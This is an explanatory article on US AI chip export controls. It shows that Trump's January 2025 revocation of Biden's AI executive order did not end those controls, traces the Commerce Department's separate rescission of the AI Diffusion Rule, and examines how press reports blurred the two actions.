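# Did Trump's revocation of Biden's AI order end the AI chip export controls?

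## The AI order and the chip controls before January 2025

President Trump did not end the Biden administration's limits on AI chip exports by revoking President Biden's executive order on AI, though some accounts of American AI policy say he did. Executive Order 14110, which Trump revoked on 20 January 2025, had never restricted chip exports. The restrictions were Commerce Department regulations. On 13 May 2025 the department announced that it would rescind the newest of them, the AI Diffusion Rule, and would not enforce it in the meantime. It removed most of that rule from the regulations on 19 November 2026. Older controls on chip sales to China stayed in force throughout.

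Since October 2022, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that writes and enforces export controls, has restricted exports of the high-performance chips that companies use to train and run large AI models. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster, describes the four years since then as an uneven but continuing expansion of those controls. What Trump ended in January 2025 depends on which legal document set the limits.

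### Executive orders and regulations

An executive order is a written instruction from the President, usually to federal agencies. Neither the Constitution nor any statute defines the term in general (Richards, 2021, *Executive Orders*, Congressional Research Service). An order has legal effect only if the President can trace it to a power in Article II of the Constitution or one delegated by Congress. It does not lapse when the President who signed it leaves office, but a successor can normally revoke it at once by signing another order, without consulting Congress. In one of Richards's examples, George H. W. Bush ordered in 1992 that most federal contractors post a notice that employees need not join a union. Clinton revoked that order with his own in 1993, George W. Bush revoked Clinton's in 2001, and Obama revoked George W. Bush's in 2009.

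Export controls, by contrast, rest on a statute, the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA). BIS sets out the controls in the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which determine which goods, software and technology need a license to leave the United States or to move between other countries. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's audit agency, explained in a legal decision, *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026), that Congress authorized the President to regulate exports and directed him to do so primarily through Commerce. The statute also allows Commerce to keep a list of controlled items, require licenses for them, investigate violations and take enforcement action. BIS needs authority from Congress to impose license requirements because they bind private companies and carry criminal and civil penalties.

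An agency normally has to follow rulemaking procedures to repeal a regulation, the Congressional Research Service explains, because the Administrative Procedure Act, the general law on how agencies make rules, defines "rulemaking" to include repeal. Usually the agency publishes a proposal in the Federal Register, the government's official journal, takes public comments, publishes a final rule and then waits at least 30 days before the rule takes effect.

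BIS can move faster because section 1762 of ECRA exempts its export rules from the advance notice, the comment period and the delay, but it still changes its regulations by publishing a rule. In November 2026, BIS extended by two months its one-year suspension of a rule on the affiliates of certain blacklisted companies. It did so through a final rule in the Federal Register, *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026), citing ECRA as its authority. Since BIS published a rule even for a two-month extension, it would probably do the same for a repeal.

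Revoking an executive order therefore does not by itself repeal a regulation. This is generally true even when an agency wrote the regulation because the order required it, since the agency's power to write it comes from a statute, which remains in force after the order is revoked.

Presidents have acted on the understanding that revoking an order does not automatically undo what agencies did under it. Richards records that when Obama revoked two of George W. Bush's orders on the rulemaking process in 2009, he separately instructed the budget director and agency heads to rescind the rules, guidelines and policies that implemented them. In a follow-up order published in the Federal Register (2025) on 31 January, Trump told three of his advisers to review all policies, regulations and other actions that agencies had taken under Biden's revoked AI order. These instructions would have had little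 purpose if revocation had already ended those rules and actions.

Presidents do sometimes rewrite regulations directly. In July 2018 Trump signed an order on the hiring of administrative law judges that itself amended three provisions of the Code of Federal Regulations. Brannon (2018), in *Can a President Amend Regulations by Executive Order?*, calls this somewhat unusual. According to the Federation of American Scientists' summary of the paper, Brannon tentatively concluded that an agency would still have to go through rulemaking for any changes it made to regulations in carrying out such an order. The 2018 method required the President to name the provisions and alter their text, whereas revoking an earlier executive order leaves the text of the EAR unchanged.

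### What Executive Order 14110 contained

Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023. Most of the 36-page official text, the Federal Register's *Executive Order 14110* (2023), assigns agencies tasks with deadlines, such as writing guidelines, commissioning studies and hiring specialists. The provisions most closely related to chips are in section 4.2.

In the order, Biden told the Secretary of Commerce to require reports from companies developing "dual-use foundation models", large general-purpose AI models that could pose serious security risks. He relied on the Defense Production Act, a statute on industrial supply for national defense. The companies had to report their training plans, who held the model weights (the numbers a model learns in training), how they protected those weights, and how the models had performed in tests for dangerous capabilities. Until Commerce set its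 own threshold, the requirement applied to any model trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, or more than 10^23 if the training data were mainly biological sequences.

Owners of very large computing clusters also had to report each cluster's location and total computing power to the government. The provisional threshold was a theoretical capacity of 10^20 operations per second within a single data center, with network links of over 100 gigabits per second between the machines. A cluster at that threshold would need about eleven and a half days at full capacity to perform 10^26 operations, so the two thresholds describe roughly the same scale of activity. The provision did not require companies to get permission to buy chips for such a cluster, and it did not limit chip exports.

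The other relevant part of section 4.2 directed Commerce to propose regulations for American cloud companies, which rent out computing power over the internet. The companies would have to report any foreign person who used their services to train a large AI model with potential for malicious cyber activity. They would also have to ensure that their foreign resellers verified the identity of foreign account holders and kept records of their names, addresses, means of payment, email addresses, telephone numbers and the IP addresses they logged in from. This is probably the closest the order came to an export control in purpose, since a foreign company that cannot buy advanced chips may try to rent them, but the proposed rules would cover renting computing power rather than exporting chips.

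Biden authorized Commerce to use the President's emergency economic powers to carry out these cloud provisions, so part of the agency's authority came from the order itself. A regulation with no other legal basis would be more vulnerable once a later president revoked the order. The chip controls do not have this weakness, because BIS issued them under ECRA.

Much of the rest of the order was guidance. The White House budget office had 150 days to issue instructions to agencies on their own use of AI, including the appointment of a chief AI officer in each agency and minimum safeguards for uses that affect people's rights or safety. The National Institute of Standards and Technology, part of the Commerce Department, was to write safety and testing guidelines for AI developers.

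No section of Biden's AI order restricts chip exports, to China or anywhere else. In section 2, Biden listed semiconductors among the key assets that dominant firms might use against competitors. In section 5.3, he told Commerce to promote competition while carrying out the CHIPS Act, the 2022 law that subsidizes American chipmaking. His examples included flexible membership of a national semiconductor center and easier access for start-ups and small firms to datasets and equipment funding. Section 11, on leadership abroad, covers technical standards and cooperation with other countries. Biden also specified in section 13 that nothing in the order should impair the authority that the law grants to an agency, including BIS's power over exports under ECRA.

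### The chip rules of 2022, 2023 and 2024

BIS released its first broad controls on AI chips on 7 October 2022, more than a year before Biden signed Executive Order 14110, so these controls could not have depended on the order. BIS issued them as an interim final rule, a regulation that takes effect while the agency is still accepting comments, and used the same form for the main chip rules that followed.

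The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) summarized its earlier chip controls in the background section of a 2024 rule, *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing*. In October 2022, BIS added three classifications to the list of controlled items: 3A090 for high-performance chips, 4A090 for computers and related products that contain them, and 3B090 for equipment essential to making advanced chips. Exporters needed a license to send these items anywhere in China. BIS also restricted what Americans could do to support the development or production of certain chips there.

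Many of the controlled chips are made outside the United States, so a rule covering only goods that leave American ports would not have covered them. BIS therefore used "foreign direct product" rules, which extend the EAR to certain foreign-made items if their makers used American technology, software or tools. The October 2022 rule added two of these, one for advanced computing items and one for supercomputers. A chip made in Asia with American design software could therefore need a U.S. license before it went to China.

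BIS cited ECRA as its legal authority. In that law, Congress directed BIS to control items that could aid threatening military programs, contribute to the spread of weapons or undermine American foreign policy, including the protection of human rights. BIS had determined that advanced chips could help China modernize its military, improve its calculations for weapons design and expand surveillance of its population.

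A year later BIS tightened the controls with two more rules, which it published on 25 October 2023, five days before Biden signed the AI order. Both took effect on 17 November. One covered chipmaking equipment, and the other, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), covered chips. According to the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, BIS changed the performance measures used to decide whether a chip is restricted, required exporters to notify it about certain chips just below the threshold, and exempted some chips for consumer products.

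The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) also extended the license requirement for chips, with a presumption of refusal, from China to Macau and all 22 countries under a US arms embargo (Country Group D:5, which includes China). According to BIS's 2024 summary, the requirement also reached Country Groups D:1 and D:4, two overlapping lists of countries that raise other security concerns. BIS extended the equipment controls to Macau and the D:5 countries. The legal basis was again ECRA.

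In the 2023 chip rule, BIS also required a license to export controlled chips anywhere in the world if the buyer or its ultimate parent, the company at the top of the chain of ownership, has its headquarters in a D:5 country or Macau. This closed a gap in controls based on destination alone, which would let a Chinese company set up a subsidiary in a country to which chips may go freely and have them delivered there.

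Suppose a data center operator in Malaysia belongs to an Irish holding company, which belongs to a firm in Shenzhen. Selling the chips to the operator requires a BIS license because its ultimate parent is Chinese, even if it has no office in China and the chips never pass through the country. Separate controls apply to destinations, so a shipment into China needs a license even if the buyer is a subsidiary of an American company.

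The headquarters requirement covers items in classifications 3A090.a, 3A090.b, 4A090.a and 4A090.b, and related products under the ".z" paragraphs, according to the law firm Holland & Knight (2026). BIS first placed the requirement in section 744.23 of the EAR and moved it to section 742.6 in the AI Diffusion Rule. The move later led companies to ask whether the requirement still applied. BIS confirmed in May 2026 that it did, as the law firm Greenberg Traurig reports in *Enforcement Pause Has Limits*.

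The last chip rule of 2024 took effect on 2 December. BIS added controls on high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that supplies AI processors with data, and on more types of chipmaking equipment. It also created new foreign direct product rules for such equipment and clarified that a software key requires the same license as the software it unlocks. The rule targeted "certain destinations or entities of concern", and BIS justified it by citing China's effort to build a self-sufficient chip industry in support of its military. In a companion rule, BIS added more companies to its Entity List of foreign parties that face special license requirements.

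Companies had to begin obeying most of the new requirements on 31 December 2024 (the compliance date), four weeks after the requirements became part of the regulations (the effective date).

The December 2024 rule came after Executive Order 14110, unlike the rules of 2022 and 2023, but BIS based it on ECRA too, citing the statute's policy of restricting items that would contribute significantly to another country's military potential. The agency invited comments until 31 January 2025. By then it had issued another chip regulation, the AI Diffusion Rule, and Trump had revoked the AI order.

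## January 2025: a new chip rule, then the revocation of the AI order

On 13 January 2025, a week before Trump took office, BIS announced the "Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion", usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, which extended its chip controls to the whole world. The White House, in *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), argued that the world's AI should run "on American rails" and warned that hostile countries were already using AI for purposes such as mass surveillance.

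### What the AI Diffusion Rule required

AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), an online copy of the regulatory text, starts its chip controls with a worldwide license requirement for the more powerful class of advanced chips (3A090.a), computers containing them (4A090.a), and related products, software and technology. For the less powerful class (3A090.b), BIS still required licenses only for the countries of concern in groups D:1, D:4 and D:5.

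BIS sorted the world into three groups and restricted exports to each differently. The most favored group was the United States and 18 close partners: Australia, Belgium, Canada, Denmark, Finland, France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, New Zealand, Norway, South Korea, Spain, Sweden, Taiwan and the United Kingdom. An exception called Artificial Intelligence Authorization let exporters ship chips to this group without a license if the buyer's ultimate parent was also in the group and the buyer certified that it would not pass the chips on improperly.

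The rule was strictest for Macau and the arms-embargoed countries of group D:5, including China. BIS would continue to presume that it should refuse licenses for exports to them.

All other countries formed a middle group, and for most of them the worldwide requirement was new. BIS would presume approval until a country reached a cap of 790 million units of "total processing performance" (TPP) for 2025 to 2027, and would then refuse further licenses. TPP multiplies a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the bit length of the numbers it processes. Nvidia's H100, a leading data-center chip, rates about 15,800, so the cap equaled roughly 50,000 H100s per country. A government that gave the United States certain assurances could have its cap raised by up to 100%.

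Before the rule, a supplier would generally have needed no license to sell H100s to a Brazilian company with no foreign owner for a data center in Brazil. Under the rule, the company could still order 1,000 chips without a license, because a low-volume exception allowed each buyer 26.9 million TPP a year, or about 1,700 H100s. An order for 10,000 would need a license and would use up a fifth of Brazil's cap. An order for 60,000 would exceed the cap, and the company would have to find another way to get the chips.

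The company's main alternative was to become a "validated end user", a data-center owner that BIS had vetted in advance. A national authorization let a company build in one specified country, with its own allowance of 633 million TPP in early 2025, rising to about 5 billion in 2027. These chips did not count against the country's cap. Companies from the United States and its 18 partners could instead seek a universal authorization to build in most of the world. According to BIS's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Regulatory Framework for the Responsible Diffusion* (2025), they would have to keep at least 75% of their controlled chips within that group, and could put no more than 7% in any other single country. American companies would also have to keep at least half of theirs in the United States.

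BIS also made an exception for the supply chain. Private companies outside the arms-embargoed countries could receive chips without a license in order to develop, produce or store them before delivery to the final customer.

The rule also contained BIS's first control on model weights, under a new classification, 4E091. It applied to models with unpublished weights that were trained using at least 10^26 operations. Exporting these weights to any country required a license, which BIS would presumptively deny if the recipient's headquarters or ultimate parent was outside the favored group. An exception let companies from that group store weights abroad, but only outside arms-embargoed countries and in facilities that met BIS's security terms. A new foreign direct product rule extended the control to certain weights produced abroad using advanced chips made with American technology.

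The rule exempted open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. It also exempted closed models less capable than the best open-weight model, even if their training had used more than 10^26 operations. The effective threshold would therefore rise as open-weight models improved.

### Dates and legal authority

BIS published the rule in the Federal Register on 15 January (90 FR 4544), but it had taken effect two days earlier, on 13 January. Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply with most of it, according to FR Tracker's copy of the official document, *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025). They had until 15 January 2026 to meet three sets of data-center security terms, covering baseline protection of chips and data, AI-specific cybersecurity, and staff vetting. BIS explained the delayed compliance dates by citing ECRA's requirement for "transparent, predictable,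 and timely" rules. It also invited comments until 15 May 2025.

BIS's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* told companies that they could use some of the new exceptions and authorizations immediately, without waiting for the compliance date. The same page says that the rule took effect on publication, which would make the date 15 January rather than 13 January. Either way, the rule was in effect before Trump's inauguration.

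BIS said in its press release that its actions were "taken under the authority of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018" and the EAR. The regulation also has a formal authority citation for each part of the EAR that it amended. The citation for part 732 begins with 50 U.S.C. 4801-4852, where the Export Control Reform Act is codified, then lists an older export statute, the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, and executive orders from 1996 and 2001. The citations for the other parts up to 772 add more executive orders, the newest from 2013. Executive Order 14110 is not in any of these citations.

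The rule overlapped somewhat with Biden's AI order. Both included the figure of 10^26 operations, and both dealt with foreign customers who rent American computing power to train AI. But BIS could have issued the rule without the order.

### Biden's data-center order and the due diligence rule

On 14 January, Biden signed another AI order, Executive Order 14141, about building data centers in the United States. It told federal agencies to lease sites for frontier AI infrastructure, according to Clifford Chance's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), a law firm briefing.

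Two days later BIS published a second chip regulation (90 FR 5298), which took effect that day and had a compliance date of 31 January. It addressed a weakness in controls based on chip performance. A foundry, a factory that makes chips to other companies' designs, may not know how powerful the finished product will be, because a customer can misstate the chip's performance or have another company package it into something more powerful after it leaves the foundry. BIS (2025) wrote that this risk was "not hypothetical" and that it had seen persistent attempts to evade the controls through intermediaries and shell companies.

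BIS had earlier told foundries to be suspicious of any chip with more than 50 billion transistors and high-bandwidth memory, but it found that chips with fewer transistors could also exceed the control threshold. Under the new rule, foundries and packaging companies needed a license to export certain advanced logic chips anywhere in the world unless they could show that the transaction was low-risk. They could do so if BIS had approved either the chip's designer or the company that packaged it. The only other way was for the designer to be "authorized", which required it to be from Taiwan or certain other places, have no ownership ties to an arms-embargoed country, and agree to provide information for the foundry to report to BIS. From April 2026, a designer would also have to apply for approval to keep that status.

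Covington's *U.S. Department of Commerce Establishes Export Control Framework* (2025) describes the two January regulations as related. The due diligence rule used the worldwide license requirement that BIS had just written into section 742.6, and it narrowed two of the AI Diffusion Rule's exceptions. But BIS issued it as a separate regulation, again under ECRA, with its own dates and comment period, so even repealing the AI Diffusion Rule would not automatically have repealed the due diligence rule.

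### 20 January: the revocation order

On his first day in office, Trump revoked Biden's AI order, Executive Order 14110, through Executive Order 14148, *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (White House, 2025). Section 2 revokes 67 executive orders and 11 presidential memoranda, and lists the AI order as item (ggg). Their subjects include racial equity, climate policy, Covid-19, drug prices and the order of succession at several departments.

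The list contains no agency regulations, so Trump did not revoke the AI Diffusion Rule there. The rule's late date doesn't explain its omission, because the last item on the list is an order that Biden signed on 16 January, the day after BIS published the rule.

In section 3(b), Trump also told the directors of the Domestic Policy Council and the National Economic Council to review all federal actions "taken pursuant to" the revoked documents, and to take the steps needed to rescind, replace or amend those actions as appropriate. The AI Diffusion Rule does not seem to be one of them, because BIS issued it under ECRA and its authority citations include none of the revoked orders.

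Even if "pursuant to" is read loosely, to cover anything that served the same policy, the rule would only have become subject to review. An official would still have had to decide to change it, and BIS would then have had to make the change. The looser reading has some support, because BIS had presented the rule as part of the Biden administration's "broader strategy" on AI.

Section 3(c) concerns national security memoranda, which are also presidential documents. Under section 4, the order does not impair the authority that the law grants to an agency, so BIS kept its powers under ECRA. In May 2026, GAO still described the AI Diffusion Rule as legally in effect, which would have been wrong if Trump had ended it in January 2025.

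### 20 January: the freeze and the trade review

New presidents regularly pause their predecessor's unfinished regulations, as the law firm Wiley notes in *Taking Stock of the Trump Administration’s Regulatory Freeze* (2025). In a memorandum on 20 January, Trump ordered all departments and agencies not to propose or issue new rules until one of his appointees had approved them, and to withdraw any rules sent to the Federal Register but not yet published. Neither instruction applied to the AI Diffusion Rule, which BIS had published five days earlier.

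Paragraph 3 is less clear. *Implementation of Regulatory Freeze* (Vaeth, 2025), the White House budget office's guidance, quotes Trump as telling agencies to "consider postponing for 60 days" the effective date of "any rules that have been published in the Federal Register" and of rules that have been issued in any manner "but have not taken effect". Read literally, the first phrase might cover a published rule already in effect, although an agency cannot postpone an effective date that has passed. NAFSA, an association for international education, took the memorandum to cover only rules that were unpublished or had an effective date after 20 January.

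That is probably the better reading, and the end of the memorandum supports it. Trump said there that he "may modify or extend" the memorandum if agencies had taken actions before noon on 20 January that frustrated its purpose (White House, 2025). He would have had less need to reserve this option if the memorandum already covered completed actions.

Trump's instruction concerned effective dates, and the AI Diffusion Rule had already taken effect, although exporters did not yet have to comply with it. A 60-day pause would have changed little for them anyway, because it would have ended on 21 March, almost two months before the compliance date. The due diligence rule had also taken effect before the freeze.

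The same day, Trump signed a trade memorandum, the White House's *America First Trade Policy* (2025), that did bear on the AI Diffusion Rule. In it he ordered a review of American export control policies and regulations, as Wiley explains in *President Trump Issues "America First" Trade Policy*. Those regulations by then included the AI Diffusion Rule as well as the older chip controls.

Reports were generally due by 1 April, according to Kelley Drye's *President Trump Issues Sweeping Trade Policy Review Directives to Key Agencies*. The law firm says they were to cover the enforcement and "enhancement" of controls on exports to strategic rivals, so officials might have recommended stricter rules as well as looser ones. The existing rules continued to apply while officials prepared their recommendations.

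### 23 January: the follow-up order on AI

Three days later, Trump signed Executive Order 14179, *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (White House, 2025). Its opening section says that the order "revokes certain existing AI policies and directives", but no later clause revokes anything. In section 5, Trump refers to Executive Order 14110 as already "revoked".

Official documents differ on which order revoked the AI order. Trump told Congress in a letter of 17 March 2025 that he had revoked it through Executive Order 14148 (White House, 2025). In a later order, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (White House, 2025), he credited Executive Order 14179 instead. The letter is correct, because only Executive Order 14148 contains the revocation.

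In Section 5(a) of the January order, Trump directed his science adviser, his adviser on AI and cryptocurrency and his national security adviser to review agency actions taken under Executive Order 14110. If they found that an action was an obstacle to American dominance in AI, agency heads were to suspend, revise or rescind it, or propose doing so, as the law allowed. If agency heads could not complete the change immediately, they were to grant any available exemptions in the meantime.

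This clause has the same limit as the January 20 order and is narrower in practice, because it concerns actions under only one order, although its mention of regulations could be read to cover the AI Diffusion Rule. The White House budget office's guidance on agencies' own use of AI was a clear example of such an action, and Trump separately gave that office 60 days to revise it. BIS, however, had issued the AI Diffusion Rule under ECRA. Even if the advisers had included the rule, agency heads would have had to change it by lawful means, and Trump again left their statutory authority intact.

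Trump also asked for an AI action plan within 180 days. The plan could recommend adding or repealing export controls, but it could not itself amend the EAR.

### The legal position on 24 January

By 24 January, Trump had revoked one of the two Biden executive orders on AI discussed here and none of the chip regulations. His revocation order covered 78 documents, but not Executive Order 14141, on data centers. He revoked the data center order on 23 July 2025 through section 4 of Executive Order 14318, according to United States Code notes reproduced by Counsel Stack.

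| Act | Position on 24 January 2025 |
|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 on AI | Revoked on 20 January |
| Agency actions under Executive Order 14110 | Not automatically revoked; under review |
| AI Diffusion Rule | In effect, with compliance mostly due on 15 May; within the general review of export controls |
| Due diligence rule | In effect, with compliance due on 31 January; within the same general review |
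| Chip rules of 2022, 2023 and 2024 | In effect; within the same general review |
| Executive Order 14141 on data centers | In effect; not on the revocation list |

BIS kept a public table of how much computing power it had licensed to each country under the AI Diffusion Rule's caps, and last updated it on 10 February, three weeks after the revocation. Lawyers also treated the rule as current. Gibson Dunn's *BIS Lays the Groundwork for Global and Metered Access* (2025) advised companies on 30 January to start preparing for the new license requirements, and predicted that the concerns behind them would continue to motivate Trump's officials.

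## May 2025: Commerce drops the rule, and reports blur the two acts

On 7 May 2025, eight days before the AI Diffusion Rule's main compliance date, Bloomberg News reported that the Trump administration planned to rescind it. Bloomberg Law's *Trump to Rescind Global Chip Curbs, Prep New AI Restrictions* (2025) described the repeal as "not yet final", but unnamed sources said officials would not enforce the rule when the date came. The administration was drafting a replacement, which would probably rely on direct negotiations with countries such as the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia.

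Bloomberg also reported that Commerce would keep enforcing its existing chip rules strictly, and that the measures aimed at China, which Trump had recently toughened, would not change. Officials intended to add restrictions on countries that had diverted chips to China, including Malaysia and Thailand. They were still discussing what to do about the rule's controls on model weights.

A Commerce spokeswoman confirmed the plan, calling "the Biden AI rule" overly complex and bureaucratic. She told Freifeld and Bajwa (2025), in *Trump administration to rescind and replace Biden-era global AI chip export curbs*, that officials "didn't like the tiered system" and thought the rule "unenforceable". She had no timetable for the replacement. According to Axios' *Trump to scrap Biden's "AI diffusion rule" Thursday in win for chipmakers*, one source expected Commerce to scrap the rule on Thursday, 8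 May, and follow it with either a new rule or an executive order. The announcement came on 13 May.

### Industry reaction

Much of the industry had wanted this outcome. Nvidia, the largest maker of AI chips, had argued that limits on third countries would push those countries closer to China, and its shares rose 3.1% after Bloomberg's first report. Oracle also stood to gain, because its planned data centers in Malaysia would have far exceeded the rule's limits. In April, seven Republican senators had written to the Commerce Secretary asking him to withdraw the rule. Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule* recounts their warning that it would drive buyers to "unregulated, cheap" Chinese substitutes.

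Lisa Su, chief executive of the chipmaker AMD, told a Senate committee that the company was "happy" to see the rule go and hoped for simpler rules, according to Nextgov's *Commerce rescinds Biden-era AI export controls*. Sam Altman of OpenAI told the same committee that "winning diffusion instead of stopping diffusion" seemed the right aim, though some guardrails should remain. Anthropic, another AI developer, had instead urged the government not to make export rules too lenient, because the United States needed to protect its technology, Axios reported.

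### The announcement and its two versions

Commerce announced the decision on Tuesday, 13 May, two days before the compliance date. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025) said the rule would have stifled innovation, burdened companies with new requirements, and damaged relations with dozens of countries by "downgrading them to second-tier status". India, Malaysia and Poland were among the countries that would have faced chip controls for the first time.

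Jeffery Kessler, the Under Secretary of Commerce for Industry and Security, told enforcement officials not to enforce the rule. BIS promised to formalize the rescission later and to issue a replacement "in the future". Companies could disregard the 15 May deadline, but the text of the rule stayed in the EAR. Jenner & Block expected BIS to formalize the rescission "shortly", but BIS did not do so until November 2026.

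In the press release, Commerce mentioned neither Biden's AI order nor Trump's revocation of it. If the revocation had ended the rule in January, Kessler would have had no reason to tell staff in May to stop enforcing it.

BIS issued the release in two versions. The first was dated 12 May, which is probably why some trackers date the announcement a day early. The law firm Akin used the first version's wording, that Commerce had "initiated a rescission", in its 13 May note, *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance* (2025), and added on 16 May that BIS had published an updated release. Another firm, Baker McKenzie, said the first version promised a Federal Register notice. Engadget's *President Biden's rule restricting US AI chip exports has been rescinded* quoted the first version's sentence on Huawei, the Chinese technology company.

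| Subject | Version dated 12 May | Version dated 13 May |
|---|---|---|
| What Commerce did | "initiated a rescission" | "announced a rescission" |
| Formal step to come | A Federal Register notice | "a regulation formalizing the rescission" |
| Huawei's Ascend AI chips | Using them "anywhere in the world violates US export controls" | Guidance on "the risks" of using Chinese advanced chips, including specific Ascend models |

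Neither verb altered the rule's legal status. "Initiated" is slightly more accurate because it implies that the process was unfinished, while "announced a rescission" could suggest that it was complete. The second version describes the formal step more exactly, because BIS needed a new regulation to remove the old one from the EAR. The biggest substantive change was on Huawei. The first version treated any use of the chips as a violation, which went further than the guidance BIS was issuing at the same time.

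### The guidance issued the same day

On 13 May, BIS published three guidance documents explaining how it would apply chip controls that it still regarded as binding. None of them amended the EAR.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Guidance on Application of General Prohibition 10 (GP10)* (2025) covers Chinese AI chips. General Prohibition 10 of the EAR forbids people to buy, sell, use, finance or service a controlled item if they know of an export violation connected with it. BIS argued that its foreign direct product rules probably covered any Chinese-designed chip powerful enough for classification 3A090, so companies probably needed a license both to send the design files to the factory and to send the finished chips back to the designer. Unless they had obtained these licenses, making the chip had probably involved a violation, and anyone who knowingly used it risked committing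 another.

BIS said it would presume that this reasoning applied to Huawei's Ascend 910B, 910C and 910D chips. It advised anyone planning to deal in such chips to confirm with the supplier that the licenses existed. Penalties could include fines, imprisonment and loss of export privileges, although BIS said it would not pursue anyone who obtained a chip solely to test its technical capabilities.

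The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Policy Statement on Controls that May Apply to Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) covers American chips used to train AI models for companies headquartered in China, Macau or another arms-embargoed country. An exporter may need a license to supply a foreign cloud provider if the exporter knows that the provider will train such a model and that the model will serve military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction. The same can apply to chips the provider already owns, because the EAR treat a change of user or use within a country as a transfer. Americans who support the training may also need a license. BIS said it might also add foreign companies to the Entity List for such training, even if they had broken no rule.

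The remaining document, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Industry Guidance to Prevent Diversion of Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), lists eleven warning signs of smuggling. They include a customer who orders large quantities of chips to a home address, a customer who bought no advanced chips before October 2022, and a data center that cannot show it has enough power and cooling to run the chips. It also recommends extra scrutiny of data centers with more than 10 megawatts of capacity for servers that use these chips.

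The diversion guidance is also good evidence that the older controls survived the announcement. In it, BIS wrote that advanced chips had been subject to export restrictions "since October 2022". It told exporters to warn customers that they would need a license to send the chips to most countries in groups D:1, D:4 and D:5, the groups that the 2023 rule covered. That advice does not include the AI Diffusion Rule's worldwide requirement.

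Lawyers disagreed about how much of the guidance was new. Jenner & Block called it "largely a restatement of existing policy". Hughes Hubbard (2025) described the presumption about Chinese chips as the first of its kind, and Freshfields' *BIS Guidance Targets PRC Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) said BIS was "effectively requiring a license" for any use of them. These views can be reconciled because the prohibition was old but depends on what a company knows, and a company that had read the guidance could no longer easily claim ignorance about an Ascend 910B. So in practice, BIS tightened the controls on the day it announced the rescission. Jenner & Block also warned companies not to assume "a comprehensive loosening" of chip exports.

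### How reports described the two acts

It is hard to find a source that clearly makes the mistaken claim that Trump ended the chip limits by revoking Biden's AI order. None of the news stories, legal notes and papers discussed below states it outright, so they give no reason to think the error was widespread. A different error, about how far Commerce had gone in May, appears more often.

The closest thing to a false statement is a mislabeled source on the reference site Longterm Wiki. The entry is titled *Commerce Department's Framework for AI Diffusion*, after the chip rule, but it covers a legal alert of 22 January 2025 from the law firm Wiley, *President Trump Revokes Biden Administration's AI EO* (2025), about the revocation of Biden's AI order. The site's summary of the alert is accurate and does not claim that Trump revoked the chip rule. But two other pages on the site cite the entry,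 and a reader who followed one of those citations would find a document apparently about the AI Diffusion Rule that described a revocation on 20 January, and could easily conclude that Trump had revoked the rule.

Other accounts name the right rule and month but mistakenly treat Commerce's May announcement as a completed repeal. Szkutak (2025), in *Trump administration officially rescinds Biden's AI diffusion rules*, reported on 13 May that Commerce had "formally rescinded" the rule. CDO Magazine's *Commerce Department Pulls Plug on AI Chip Export Restrictions* (2025) used the same words on 20 May. So did Werner (2025), in *Commerce Department Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule, Tightens Global Chip Export Controls*, on 27 May, while also noting that BIS "will publish a formal notice of the rescission". The policy tracker Digital Policy Alert marks the rule as "revoked" on 12 May. *Sovereign by necessity*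 (2026), a paper on AI export controls, still used the shorthand in August 2026 that the administration "rescinded it in May 2025", though it correctly added that the underlying legal authority remained intact.

Many reports also said the rule would "take effect" on 15 May, though that was only its compliance date. That wording makes the May announcement look like the cancellation of a proposal, when the rule was already part of the EAR.

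Some of the wording is ambiguous rather than false. On 21 January, The Washington Times (2025) described the revocation of Biden's order as "undoing government-imposed constraints on the emerging technology". A reader who knew that Biden had also limited chip exports might reasonably have counted those limits among the constraints.

Several headlines in May were broader than the stories beneath them. Mintz's *Trump Repeals Biden AI Chip Controls and FTC Scrutinizes AI Claims* (2025) appeared on 8 May, before Commerce had formally announced anything. The law firm reported only a plan to repeal one rule and noted that the administration had kept and even strengthened other controls. Bajwa's Reuters brief of the same date, *Trump administration will rescind Biden-era AI chip export curbs, Bloomberg News reports* (2025), did not name the rule. Nextgov's headline announced the end of "AI export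 controls", but its first sentence concerned a single rule and mentioned new steps to strengthen chip controls. AP News' 14 May story, *Trump administration rescinds curbs on AI chip exports to foreign markets* (2025), also had an opening more precise than its headline. Someone who read only these headlines might have believed that no chip limits were left, but would at least have dated the change to May.

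Correct accounts began to appear within a day of the revocation. On 21 January, *Trump revokes Biden executive order on addressing AI risks* (Shepardson, 2025) mentioned the Commerce chip restrictions as a separate measure from the previous week. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) was more explicit, reporting on 22 January that Trump "hasn't yet weighed in" on the chip export rules. Two days later, the law firm DLA Piper (2025) wrote that the rules faced "an uncertain future" under a president who had already repealed the AI order. In February, *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) treated the order and the chip controls as two elements of American policy, noting that the order had been revoked while the controls had apparently "survived into the Trump era".

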